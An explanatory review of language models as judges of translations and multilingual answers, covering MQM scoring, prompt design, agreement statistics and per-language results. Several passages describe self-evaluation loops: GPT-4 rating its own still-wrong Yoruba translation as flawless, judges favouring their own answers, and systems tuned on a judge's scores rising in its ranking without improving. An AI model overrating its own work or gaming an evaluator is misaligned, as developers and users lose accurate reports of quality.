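# Language models as judges of bilingual text, and the risks of self-evaluation loops

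## Judges, bilingual text and self-evaluation loops

A judge is a language model that scores a text, picks the better of two texts, or lists the errors in one. Developers use judges to rank translation systems, compare chatbots and sort good training examples from bad. Much of the text they judge is now in more than one language, and a judge may understand some of those languages better than others. A judge may also assess text it wrote itself, and the result may then determine what it writes next or how its developers train it. If such a judge misreads one of its languages or rates its own work too generously, the mistake carries over into the next text or the next model.

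The judge receives a prompt containing the text to assess and any material needed to assess it, such as the original question or source text, a list of criteria, and sometimes a trusted answer. It may return a number, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written comment. For example, *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gave GPT-4 a source sentence, its translation, a list of error types and three worked examples, and the model returned the errors it found, each with a severity. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) asks a newer OpenAI model for one quality score per segment (a sentence or short passage), without a list of errors or a justification. In both cases the model generates its verdict as text, so the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the language can all affect the result.

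### Why models took over from human raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models choose between chatbot answers, and GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. They also described biases that researchers still test for. Judges favoured some answers because of their position in the prompt, and favoured longer answers whether or not they were better. Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges also favoured their own answers, but had too little data to be sure.

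Money and time explain much of the switch from human raters to model judges. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) scaled up from their own English–Russian annotation to estimate the cost of marking errors in 10,000 translated segments. One pass by professional linguists would cost about $48,920 and take roughly 3,540 hours. A judge that makes one model call per segment would cost between $20 and $385, depending on the model. The estimate for linguists excludes recruiting and training raters, which must be repeated for each new language pair, and the estimate for the model excludes the human ratings still needed to check the judge.

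Older automatic scores were also cheap, but they were crude. BLEU, the best known of them, counts the runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. But a sentence has a large and usually unknown set of correct translations, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. BLEU therefore marks down a good translation that words things differently from the human one, and it can reward a bad translation that uses the same words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, give the example of a Yoruba sentence whose human translation speaks of four-month-old mice "that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". Swapping the two adjectives reverses the claim but keeps exactly the same words. On test data from 2022, Kocmi and Federmann found that BLEU ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human raters 71% of the time,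 against 89% for their GPT-4 judge. Word overlap is even less useful for open questions to a chatbot, which have no single right answer.

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition for evaluation methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older methods, which compare with a human translation, beat them on single segments. A system's ranking averages scores over many texts, so errors partly cancel. This matters for self-evaluation because a model revising its own paragraph relies on a single verdict, without that averaging.

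### Four bilingual settings

"Bilingual" covers several different jobs, and they call for different knowledge.

The most familiar task is scoring a translation. GPT-4 turned the Yoruba sentence into one about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". The English is odd but grammatical, and a judge that could read only English would find little wrong with it. In the Yoruba, "four" is the animals' age in months, and they used to have diabetes but no longer do. To catch these errors, the judge must be able to read Yoruba or have a trusted translation for comparison. It also needs a standard for what counts as faithful, which depends more on translation practice than on vocabulary.

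A judge may also be given the same question and answers in two languages, one at a time. Suppose a user asks for exactly three tips on sleeping better, and one answer gives three while the other gives five. A judge that picks the first answer in English should pick it again when the question and both answers are translated into Chinese. To do this, it needs to understand each language well enough to apply the same standard in both. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, ran this kind of test on 419 items, each with a known better answer. Yin instructed the translating model to preserve every error, because if it cut the five tips to three, the correct verdict would change and the test would no longer show whether the judge is consistent across languages.

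Judging is harder when the two answers are in different languages, such as an English and a Swahili answer to a question about vaccines. The judge has to compare their content and ignore any difference in fluency. Yin isolated this problem by pairing a good English answer with its Chinese translation, so that the correct verdict is a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) used answers in English and a second language. When the question was in the second language, some judges almost always chose the English answer, and others almost always chose the one in the language of the question. Preferring the question's language is not necessarily a bias, since someone who asks in Swahili may reasonably want an answer in Swahili. The judge has no basis for deciding how much that should count unless the prompt specifies it.

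Finally, a single text may mix two languages. A Chinese programmer might write "这个 function 有 bug", meaning that the function has a bug. Such switching is common in technical, educational and online writing, and a judge has to know which words bilingual people normally leave in English. A rubric written for translation can mislead the judge. For example, Kocmi and Federmann's list of errors includes "untranslated text". An English noun left in a translated Chinese manual may well be an error, but a judge using this list could also penalize one in a chat message, where people normally write this way.

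Researchers have studied all this much less than judging in English. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), reports that a keyword search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research, found 650 papers on judging by language models. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual work or languages with little training text, and 33 of those actually used a model as an evaluator. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and the survey found a tendency to trust the judge's verdicts too readily.

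### Scores, pairs and references

A judge model can score one text by itself (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks of both. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and may drift when the developer swaps in another judge model, while the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Popov and colleagues tried an intermediate method, in which the judge sees two translations of the same source together and reports on each. Compared with pointwise judging, this improved the ranking for accuracy and fluency with all three models they tried, but it did not improve error detection overall.

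A reference is a trusted translation or answer, usually human, that the judge gets for comparison. It lets a judge with weak Yoruba notice the missing months. It can also mislead the judge, because it is only one of many good translations, and a judge that sticks too closely to it will score the others too low. Scoring a translation from the source alone is called quality estimation, and both of the translation judges described at the start work this way. In everyday use this is often the only option, because a person who already had a trusted translation would seldom need the machine's.

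Trained metrics, which predate prompted judges, are models that learn from human ratings to score translations. COMET and MetricX are common examples. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska et al., 2025) describes both main types. MetricX-25 produces a single number and was trained on ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023, while GemSpanEval marks the errors in the text and classifies them. A user can give a prompted judge new criteria by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt, but a trained metric generally needs new ratings, and for many languages nobody has collected any.

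### Counting errors with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) calculates a translation's score from its errors instead of relying on the rater's overall impression. The rater marks each error and records its type (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces guidelines for human raters that define a minor error as wording or grammar that could be better or more natural, and a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read.

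Freitag and colleagues worked out the weights that most later studies use. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one, and settled on 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the power to tell them apart. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, so the worst score was 25. There were exceptions: a minor punctuation slip cost only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse cost the full 25. Xu and colleagues use the basic weights with a minus sign, so that higher is better:

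score = −(number of minor errors) − 5 × (number of major errors), with a floor of −25.

A perfect translation scores 0. Two major errors and one minor error give −11, the same score a human rater gave GPT-4's sentence about the four rats. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, the best human translation lost 0.75 points per segment on average, and the best machine translation lost 2.02. Differences of one or two points therefore matter, and a judge that scored one system ten points too high would hide them. Scales vary between studies, so MQM scores from two papers are comparable only if the weights match. Kocmi and Federmann's prompt, for instance, has a third severity, "critical", above major.

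### Agreement, consistency and fairness

People who ask whether a judge is "reliable" may have any of three things in mind, and each needs its own test.

To measure agreement, researchers check whether the judge gives texts similar scores to those from human raters, or picks the same winners. The choice of raters matters. Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators who marked errors ranked translation systems quite differently from the crowd workers and other raters behind the official WMT results.

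Consistency across languages is the extent to which a judge agrees with itself when the same content is presented in another language. The flip rate measures how often the verdict changes. Calculating it requires a careful translation but no human ratings.

A model judge shows self-preference when it rates its own translations higher than their quality warrants. It may rank them first because they are the best, so a test for self-preference needs an outside measure of quality.

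A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. On the items in Yin's test that weren't written to trick a judge, four judges picked the right answer 92.7% of the time on average in English, but their verdicts changed in 12.9% of comparisons when the same items appeared in Chinese. A judge that always chose the longer answer would rarely change its verdict between languages, but it would often be wrong. A judge might also be unfair even if it rates other systems' translations much as a professional would, because it can miss faults in its own translations that come from gaps in its knowledge. For example, a model that misreads a Yoruba phrase while translating will probably misread it again while judging. A judge that added five points to every text would disagree with people on every score without favouring its own work.

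### Two kinds of loop

In self-refinement, a model revises a text using its own feedback, without changing its weights. The model writes a draft, comments on it and scores it, then uses the comments to write a new version. In the procedure that Xu and colleagues studied, the new version replaces the old one only if the model scores it higher, and the cycle runs for a fixed number of rounds. GPT-4 scored its first translation of the Yoruba sentence −11 and its two revisions −10 and 0, so the rule accepted both revisions. The human scores were −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 rated the final version as flawless, although it still mistranslated the four-month-old mice as four rats.

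Unlike self-refinement, self-rewarding training changes the model's weights. The model typically writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and its developers then adjust it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The new version can repeat the process. A wrong verdict in self-refinement spoils one text, but in training it can affect everything the model writes afterwards and how it judges in the next round. A similar problem can arise when one model is tuned on the scores of another. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used model judges alongside trained metrics, warns that developers may have used such judges to optimise the systems being ranked. Partly for that reason, it treats human evaluation as indispensable. In this distortion, called metric interference, a system tuned on a judge's scores may rise in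 that judge's ranking without translating any better.

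## Setting up a model to score bilingual text

Two prompts from 2023 became templates for judging translations with a language model. The simpler one, GEMBA-DA, comes from *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023). "DA" stands for direct assessment, a method of collecting human ratings. The judge receives the names of the two languages, the source sentence, the translation and, optionally, a human reference translation. It returns a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". To rate a whole system, the developer averages the segment scores. The prompt contains no examples and no rule for how many points to deduct for a particular mistake.

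GEMBA-MQM, the error-listing prompt described earlier, followed later that year. Kocmi and Federmann used the same three worked examples for every language pair. They expected examples chosen for each pair to work better, but a fixed set let people judge a new pair without first collecting annotated translations. An early version of the prompt included a category for local conventions such as currencies and date formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo placed 32% of the errors it reported in this category, including the word "Euros" in a correct translation from Czech. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, the model reported about half of those errors under other categories and stopped reporting the rest. The list of categories therefore affects both how many errors a judge reports and how it labels them.

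### Which model to use

Popov and colleagues gave twelve general models the same prompt and 600 English–Russian translations that professional linguists had also marked. They measured recall (the share of the experts' errors that the judge found), precision (the share of the judge's errors that the experts had marked too) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

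They also measured how often the judge picked the better of two translations of the same source. The table shows some of the results, in percent. ORBIT-SC is the prompt they developed, and xCOMET-XXL is a trained metric that marks errors.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 | Better translation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ORBIT-SC | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ORBIT-SC | 45.0 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 74.7 |
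| Claude Opus 4.6, ORBIT-SC | 47.8 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ORBIT-SC | 41.8 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.4, GEMBA-MQM | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| Another human expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |

The best model depends on the job. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, which suits someone preparing a text for an editor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better at picking the better of two translations. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about twelve errors per segment where an expert marked about five, and it picked the better translation only slightly more often than chance. The prompt also mattered a great deal. With GEMBA-MQM, GPT-5.4 found fewer than half as many of the experts' errors as it did with ORBIT-SC.

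In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine prompting strategies across a much wider range of languages. They used four open-weight models (which anyone can download) as judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. The 27 languages ranged from English, French, German and Spanish, through Catalan, Persian and Arabic, to Hausa, Swahili and 18 languages with very little training text, including Yoruba, Amharic and Wolof. The judges gave 1.07 million scores, from 1 to 5, to translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems.

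To find out what moved the scores, Mehrabi and colleagues calculated the share of the variation that went with each factor:

η² = variation associated with the factor / total variation.

The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. Their combination accounted for a further 5.6%, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. On translation, excluding one dataset with large differences in quality between languages, the judge accounted for 4.8%, the strategy for 3.5% and the combination for 11.4%. The four judges agreed moderately on which strategies gave higher translation scores in the best-resourced languages (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all in the lowest-resourced languages (0.04).

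The prompt seems to matter less in these results than in Popov and colleagues', but the two studies measured different things. Mehrabi and colleagues mostly had the judges score human-written texts, which deserve high marks. Average scores for translation and question answering were above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for a better prompt to make a difference. Popov and colleagues tested whether judges could find real errors. Both studies give a reason to test the judge and the prompt together, in the languages the judge will read.

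Some developers train models specifically to judge in many languages. One example is M-Prometheus, a suite of open judges. Another, Hercule, learns to score a non-English answer against an English reference answer, which helps when no reference exists in the answer's language. Neither Popov and colleagues nor Mehrabi and colleagues tested M-Prometheus or Hercule, so their studies don't show whether such a judge beats a strong general model. Mehrabi and colleagues cite Fu and Liu (2025), who compared judges in 25 languages and found that neither multilingual training nor greater size made their verdicts more consistent.

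Trained metrics remain a serious alternative for ranking. In the table, xCOMET-XXL picked the better translation about as often as GPT-5.4 did with GEMBA-MQM, though it found fewer errors. In a 2023 test on unpublished data, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 ranked 96.5% of system pairs correctly, against 95.2% for a combination of xCOMET models. On a combined measure that also covered single segments, the xCOMET combination led by 0.825 to 0.802. A downloaded metric also stays the same, whereas Kocmi and Federmann warn that a company can change or withdraw a proprietary model, and then nobody can repeat the measurement.

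A developer can also use a general model to train a metric that takes less compute to run. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) trained one version of COMET on errors marked by GPT-4o and another on errors marked by people. The GPT-4o version's scores had a higher linear correlation with human scores for Chinese–English (0.513 against 0.470) but a lower one for English–German (0.447 against 0.503).

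### A score, a list of errors or a comparison

Suppose a French notice reads "La pharmacie est fermée lundi. Apportez votre ordonnance et une pièce d'identité." A model translates it as "The pharmacy is open on monday. Bring your prescription and a identity document." "Open" should be "closed", which is a major error. The small "m" in "monday" and the "a" before "identity" are minor errors. With the basic MQM weights, the score is

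−5 − 1 − 1 = −7.

GEMBA-DA has no such rule. One judge might return 85 because most of the notice is right, and another might return 40 because the reader will walk to a closed pharmacy. Both scores would fit the instructions. Some prompts define even less. *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reproduces a prompt for a score out of 100 that doesn't explain either end of the scale.

In practice GPT-4 used only a few values. When Kocmi and Federmann ran GEMBA-DA without a reference, about 60% of the scores were 95. The averages still ranked systems well, because better systems got a 95 more often. But a user can't rank two translations that both scored 95, and an editor can't use the score to locate the word "open".

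A single score is still convenient for sorting a large number of translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used GEMBA-DA to decide which Pali–English translations a person with limited time should check first. Each translation's risk was 100 minus its score, averaged over three judges. The study used a single score rather than an error list because one number is easier to calibrate as a measure of risk.

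An obvious compromise is to have the judge list the errors and then state the total. Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *MITRA-Swarm*, did this with GPT-4o mini on English translations of 1,000 Sanskrit verses. Their prompt gave the judge the formula:

score = 100 − 25 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − minor errors, with a floor of 0.

The pharmacy notice would get 93, so a judge that listed the same three errors but gave it 85 would be 8 points below the score its own list implies. GPT-4o mini's stated score disagreed with its list on 96.4% of the items, and the average gap was 16.37 points. By comparison, the full translation system that Bhardwaj and colleagues were testing beat their simplest one by only 0.63 points. GPT-4o mini probably wrote down an overall impression, as it would for GEMBA-DA, and never did the sum. Adding three worked examples helped, but on a smaller sample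 the stated score still disagreed with the list 79.3% of the time, by 8.46 points on average.

The remedy is to ignore the stated total and have a program recompute it from the errors, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did for all their reported results. The original GEMBA-MQM prompt already leaves the sum to the user. A program can read the list of errors more easily if it comes in a fixed format such as JSON. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adapted GEMBA-MQM to return JSON with an explanation of each error. Recomputing corrects the arithmetic but not the judgement. If the judge overlooks "open", the program gives the notice 98, and if the judge calls it a critical error, the program gives 73.

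Judges also tend to list more errors than people do. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment in Wang and colleagues' Chinese–English data, while human annotators marked 1.59. Many of the extra errors were real. For instance, GPT-4o marked "The battery is working" as a mistranslation of "电池在用", which means the battery is in use. To bring the count closer to the human one, Wang and colleagues had the model rate each error's severity from 1 to 5. They discarded errors rated 1 or 2, counted 3s as minor, and counted 4s and 5s as major. This cut the errors per segment from about 2.7 to 1.4 and slightly improved agreement with human scores.

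Popov and colleagues' method of showing the judge two translations together raised Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct picks from 68.0% to 73.3% but lowered its recall from 38.9% to 32.5%. Swapping the order of the two translations made no statistically significant difference.

### With or without a reference

In early tests, Kocmi and Federmann had GPT-4 score translations with and without a reference translation. With GEMBA-DA, adding a reference raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 87.6% to 89.8%. With a prompt that asked the model to sort translations into five quality classes, it lowered the share from 91.2% to 89.1%. On single segments, GEMBA-DA agreed with human raters better without a reference for English–Russian and Chinese–English, but worse for English–German. So for a strong judge and well-resourced languages, the lack of a reference need not be a serious handicap.

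Weaker judges may need a reference more. With the five quality classes, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.5% with a reference to 62.0% without one, though with GEMBA-DA it did about equally well in both cases. None of these tests covered a language with little training text, such as Yoruba, where a judge is more likely to need a reference.

### The language of the instructions

A user who wants a model to judge Yoruba text can write the instructions in English or translate them into Yoruba. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the model. Translated instructions raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points out of 5, but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. Aya's scores fell most in Yoruba (2.16 points), Hausa (1.56) and Swahili (1.20), even though its developers trained it to follow instructions in many languages.

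Higher scores don't necessarily mean a model is a better judge. Gemma's scores also had more room to rise, since it gave human-written answers to questions an average of only 2.29 with plain English instructions, and other strategies raised its scores too. But human ratings of translations involving African languages support the same choice of instructions for each model. Gemma's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.455 with translated instructions and 0.406 with English instructions that warned it not to penalize other languages. Aya's was 0.219 with translated instructions and 0.326 with the English warning.

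Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's drop, but they can't easily explain all of it, since Gemma's scores in Yoruba rose by 0.76. Averaging over several judges can hide such effects. With translated instructions, large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, leaving an average gap of only 0.009 points between English and the lowest-resourced languages.

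Mehrabi and colleagues also had the judge translate the text into English before scoring it. Of the strategies whose results they highlight, this one produced the scores that agreed least with human ratings. The best strategy on average was to tell the judge, in English, that it was a professional translator who specialized in the language pair, but Gemma judged the African translations better with translated instructions.

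### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts have the model reason step by step before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. Mehrabi and colleagues tested this on summaries, questions and maths, but not on translation. On summaries, reasoning made scores more consistent across languages. The standard deviation of the language averages, divided by their mean, was 0.021 with reasoning and 0.031 with a plain prompt. The overall figures were much further apart, at 0.036 and 0.135, but the plain prompt's figure includes translation, where scores varied most. In maths, scores with reasoning favoured English over the lowest-resourced languages by 0.54 points, although each language had only eight problems.

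Listing translation errors already makes the judge examine the text before anyone computes a score, and extra steps seem to add little. Kocmi and Federmann compared GEMBA-MQM, which uses a single-step prompt, with EAPrompt, which has the model analyse errors in several steps. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and no reference, EAPrompt ranked 89.4% of system pairs correctly. GEMBA-MQM ranked 89.8% correctly with its local-conventions category and 86.5% without it, so removing that category made more difference than adding the extra steps.

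Having the same model check its work helped only a little. Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the list of errors it had found. When it could only add errors, recall rose from 51.5% to 58.4%, but precision fell from 46.2% to 40.5%. When it could also edit the list, F1 rose only from 48.7 to 49.1. Merging the lists of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised F1 to 52.1, but cost about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, compared with $85 for GPT-5.4 alone. Merging three runs of the same model reached 50.8, so some of the benefit came from several attempts and the rest from using different models.

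### Examples in the prompt

Examples can improve a judge more than longer instructions. When Popov and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 without separate worked examples, it reached an F1 of 34.2 with brief instructions and 31.2 with full definitions of every error type. Adding short sample errors to the definitions raised F1 to 39.3, and then adding two fully worked translations, chosen to cover most error types and severities, raised it to 44.8. With those two translations, the brief instructions scored slightly higher than the full ones, at 45.7.

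The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples that Popov and colleagues adapted from the public WMT annotations lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. Only examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on consistently improved the results. Using more than two examples improved the results little on average, and using only one made them less stable. An example can also help the judge detect a kind of error it would otherwise miss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reported no omissions until the prompt included an example of one.

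The examples don't always have to be in the language pair being judged. Popov and colleagues used their two English–Russian examples to judge other pairs, and compared the results with those from examples in the matching pair. With the English–Russian examples, F1 was almost the same for English–German (39.2 against 39.1) and slightly higher for Chinese–English (50.0 against 48.4). Their prompt also beat GEMBA-MQM on Czech–German and English–Italian, but not on English–Chinese, where F1 was 18.3 against 18.5. They didn't test any language with little training text, so someone judging Yoruba would first have to check whether Russian examples help.

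## Checking the judge against human raters

Before relying on a judge of Yoruba text, a developer has to collect ratings of sample texts from Yoruba speakers and compare them with the judge's. The same scores can look excellent by one measure of agreement and poor by another.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high by luck. Suppose a person and a judge each call 80% of translations "good" and 20% "bad", and they agree on 80% of them. If both had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would say "good" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "bad" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% of the translations without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this chance agreement:

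κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that called every translation "good" would also agree with this person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more raters by counting the pairs who agree. If two raters prefer answer A and the third calls it a tie, one of the three pairs agrees on that item.

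In their basic forms, both kappas treat labels as separate categories, so scores of 90 and 91 count as a disagreement just as much as 90 and 10 do. Correlation suits numerical scores better, since it measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. But it ignores any constant difference, and a judge that added five points to every text would correlate perfectly with a person who didn't. Krippendorff's alpha (α) does penalize this:

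α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Alpha falls below 0 when raters disagree systematically. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

To compare whole systems, researchers average each system's scores and check whether the judge ranks the systems in the same order as people. Kendall's tau (τ) is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so a judge that reversed five of them would have a tau of (40 − 5) / 45 = 0.78. Kocmi and Federmann used the share of pairs ranked correctly, which gives the same information and would be 89% here.

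### Ranking systems and scoring single texts

A judge can rank systems well even if its scores for single texts are mostly noise. Suppose system A's translations are 2 points better than system B's on every text, on a 100-point scale, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. On one text, the judge would score A's translation higher only about 54% of the time. Over 1,000 texts, the errors would nearly cancel, and the judge would rank A first about 99.9% of the time.

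A judge's errors cancel only if they affect both systems being compared alike. A judge that gives every text ten points too many will still rank the systems correctly. If it gives the extra points to only one system's texts, adding more texts will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The 2025 WMT competition compared 48 metrics and judges with human ratings in 16 language pairs. In 14 of these pairs, two people rated each translation by marking its errors and then choosing a score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The organizers measured agreement separately for whole systems and for individual segments.

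For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the human scores and the judge's scores support the same winner. For each pair of systems, the human scores give a p-value (how easily chance alone could produce such an advantage), and the judge's scores give another. The pair then earns

1 − |human p-value − judge's p-value|.

If the human scores give 0.02 and the judge's give 0.30, the pair earns 0.72. A judge therefore loses credit if its scores make a difference look certain when the human scores leave it in doubt. For segments, the organizers compared translations of the same source and counted how often the judge and the human raters agreed on which one was better or that both were equally good.

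The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* reports that the three metrics that did best on individual segments were much simpler than the language models that did best on whole systems. One of the three, chrF, counts the runs of characters that a translation shares with a human reference. The other two, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, compare numerical representations of the words. All three used a reference, while many of the other judges, including a new version of GEMBA, were given only the source and the translation. That difference may explain part of the result. The organizers still found the result surprising, because trained metrics had done better in recent years, and they called for more analysis.

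The organizers of the translation competition didn't use a model judge in their automatic ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least training text. According to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, nobody had established that their main metrics were reliable for these languages. They used a version of chrF instead because they had good reference translations, although chrF often correlates poorly with human ratings. For the other 30 pairs, they kept GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, even though Command A officially supports only 23 languages. They justified this by the judges' strong agreement with each other and with other metrics. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since automatic judges can miss the same errors.

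### How agreement varies by language

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models rate the same WMT25 translations as human raters. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. The instructions told both people and models to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of 0. The human raters did so, and agreement among them (alpha) was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, and alpha between the models and the human raters was negative.

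The organizers had anticipated a similar problem, so their judge's prompt named the target language to keep fluent text in the wrong language from earning a high score. Almaghout and colleagues' result suggests that this may not be enough for closely related varieties. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends running a metric such as chrF alongside the judge when a reference exists. A translation into the wrong variety will share fewer character sequences with an Egyptian Arabic reference, so the low chrF score can alert the user.

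Across all the languages, Almaghout and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. They replaced one person's ratings with the model's, recalculated alpha, and repeated this for each person. The table shows the results for 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, such as news or fiction.

| Model | Model agreed better | No significant difference | People agreed better |
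|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 13 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 9 | 32 |

The results varied by language as well as by model. For English–Japanese, Gemini and Qwen agreed with people better than people agreed with one another in every type of text. For English–Bhojpuri, people agreed with one another much better than with the models. For English–Maasai, there was almost no agreement. Nearly all the alphas, including those between people, were below the 0.667 threshold, which Almaghout and colleagues doubt is realistic for such a subjective task.

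The models had the most trouble with minor errors. On English–German and Chinese–English translations from 2023, people's marks for minor errors matched one another with an F1 of 0.33, while the models matched people at only 0.12 to 0.17. The gap was narrower for major errors, where people matched one another at 0.45 and the models matched people at 0.31 to 0.43. As translation systems improve, minor errors account for more of the difference between them, so this weakness will matter more. The models were also bad at locating errors by character count, and at least 80% of the positions they gave didn't match the words they had quoted. Almaghout and colleagues had to search for the quoted words instead, and anyone using a judge to highlight errors should probably do the same.

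The most detailed evidence on chatbot answers comes from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, half of them about local culture. One Kannada question asked why film actors become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Three people and GPT-4 then made 21,690 comparisons between pairs of answers. They also rated 2,880 answers one at a time for language quality, how well the answer did the task, and whether it contained invented facts.

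Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people fairly well when choosing between two answers, but less well when rating one, especially in Bengali and Odia. It declared fewer ties than people did and usually gave higher scores. The people didn't always agree with each other either, and their Fleiss' kappa on the paired comparisons was 0.54. On the leaderboards, GPT-4 and people agreed that GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B were among the best models and the basic 7-billion-parameter models among the worst, but models that differ so much are easy to rank. When scoring answers one at a time, GPT-4 rated its own very highly, while people put them somewhere in the middle. Using more questions wouldn't have averaged this error away. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to how well current judges read Odia, but they show why one agreement figure for ten languages isn't enough.

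### When people disagree

Disagreement between people limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with theirs. Suppose each person's score is the text's true quality plus some random error of their own. If two people's scores correlate at 0.36, even a judge whose scores equaled the true quality would correlate with either person's scores at only √0.36 = 0.60. Averaging more people's scores raises this limit, because their errors partly cancel. With three such people, the same judge would correlate with their average at 0.79.

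A judge can therefore agree with people better than they agree with one another and still be mediocre. In this example, a judge that correlated with each person at 0.45 would exceed the 0.36 correlation between people but fall well short of the 0.60 it could have reached. A similar caution applies to Popov and colleagues' English–Russian results, where GPT-5.4 matched the reference annotations slightly better than another human expert did.

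Almaghout and colleagues saw something similar in their own set of web translations, which covered 70 language pairs. In pairs without English, three of the four models agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with one another, but people also agreed with one another less in these pairs than in pairs with English. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human ratings was negative or close to zero. Gemini agreed with one round much better than with the other, which suggests a problem with the round it matched less well. A judge can therefore help find bad human ratings, but someone still has to check the texts, because Gemini might make the same mistakes as the raters it agreed with.

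The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, is a formal procedure for deciding whether a model could replace a human annotator. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi label the same translations. The researcher leaves out Ana and checks whether the model's labels match Ben's and Chidi's as well as Ana's do. The researcher repeats this for Ben and Chidi, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the model does well enough overall.

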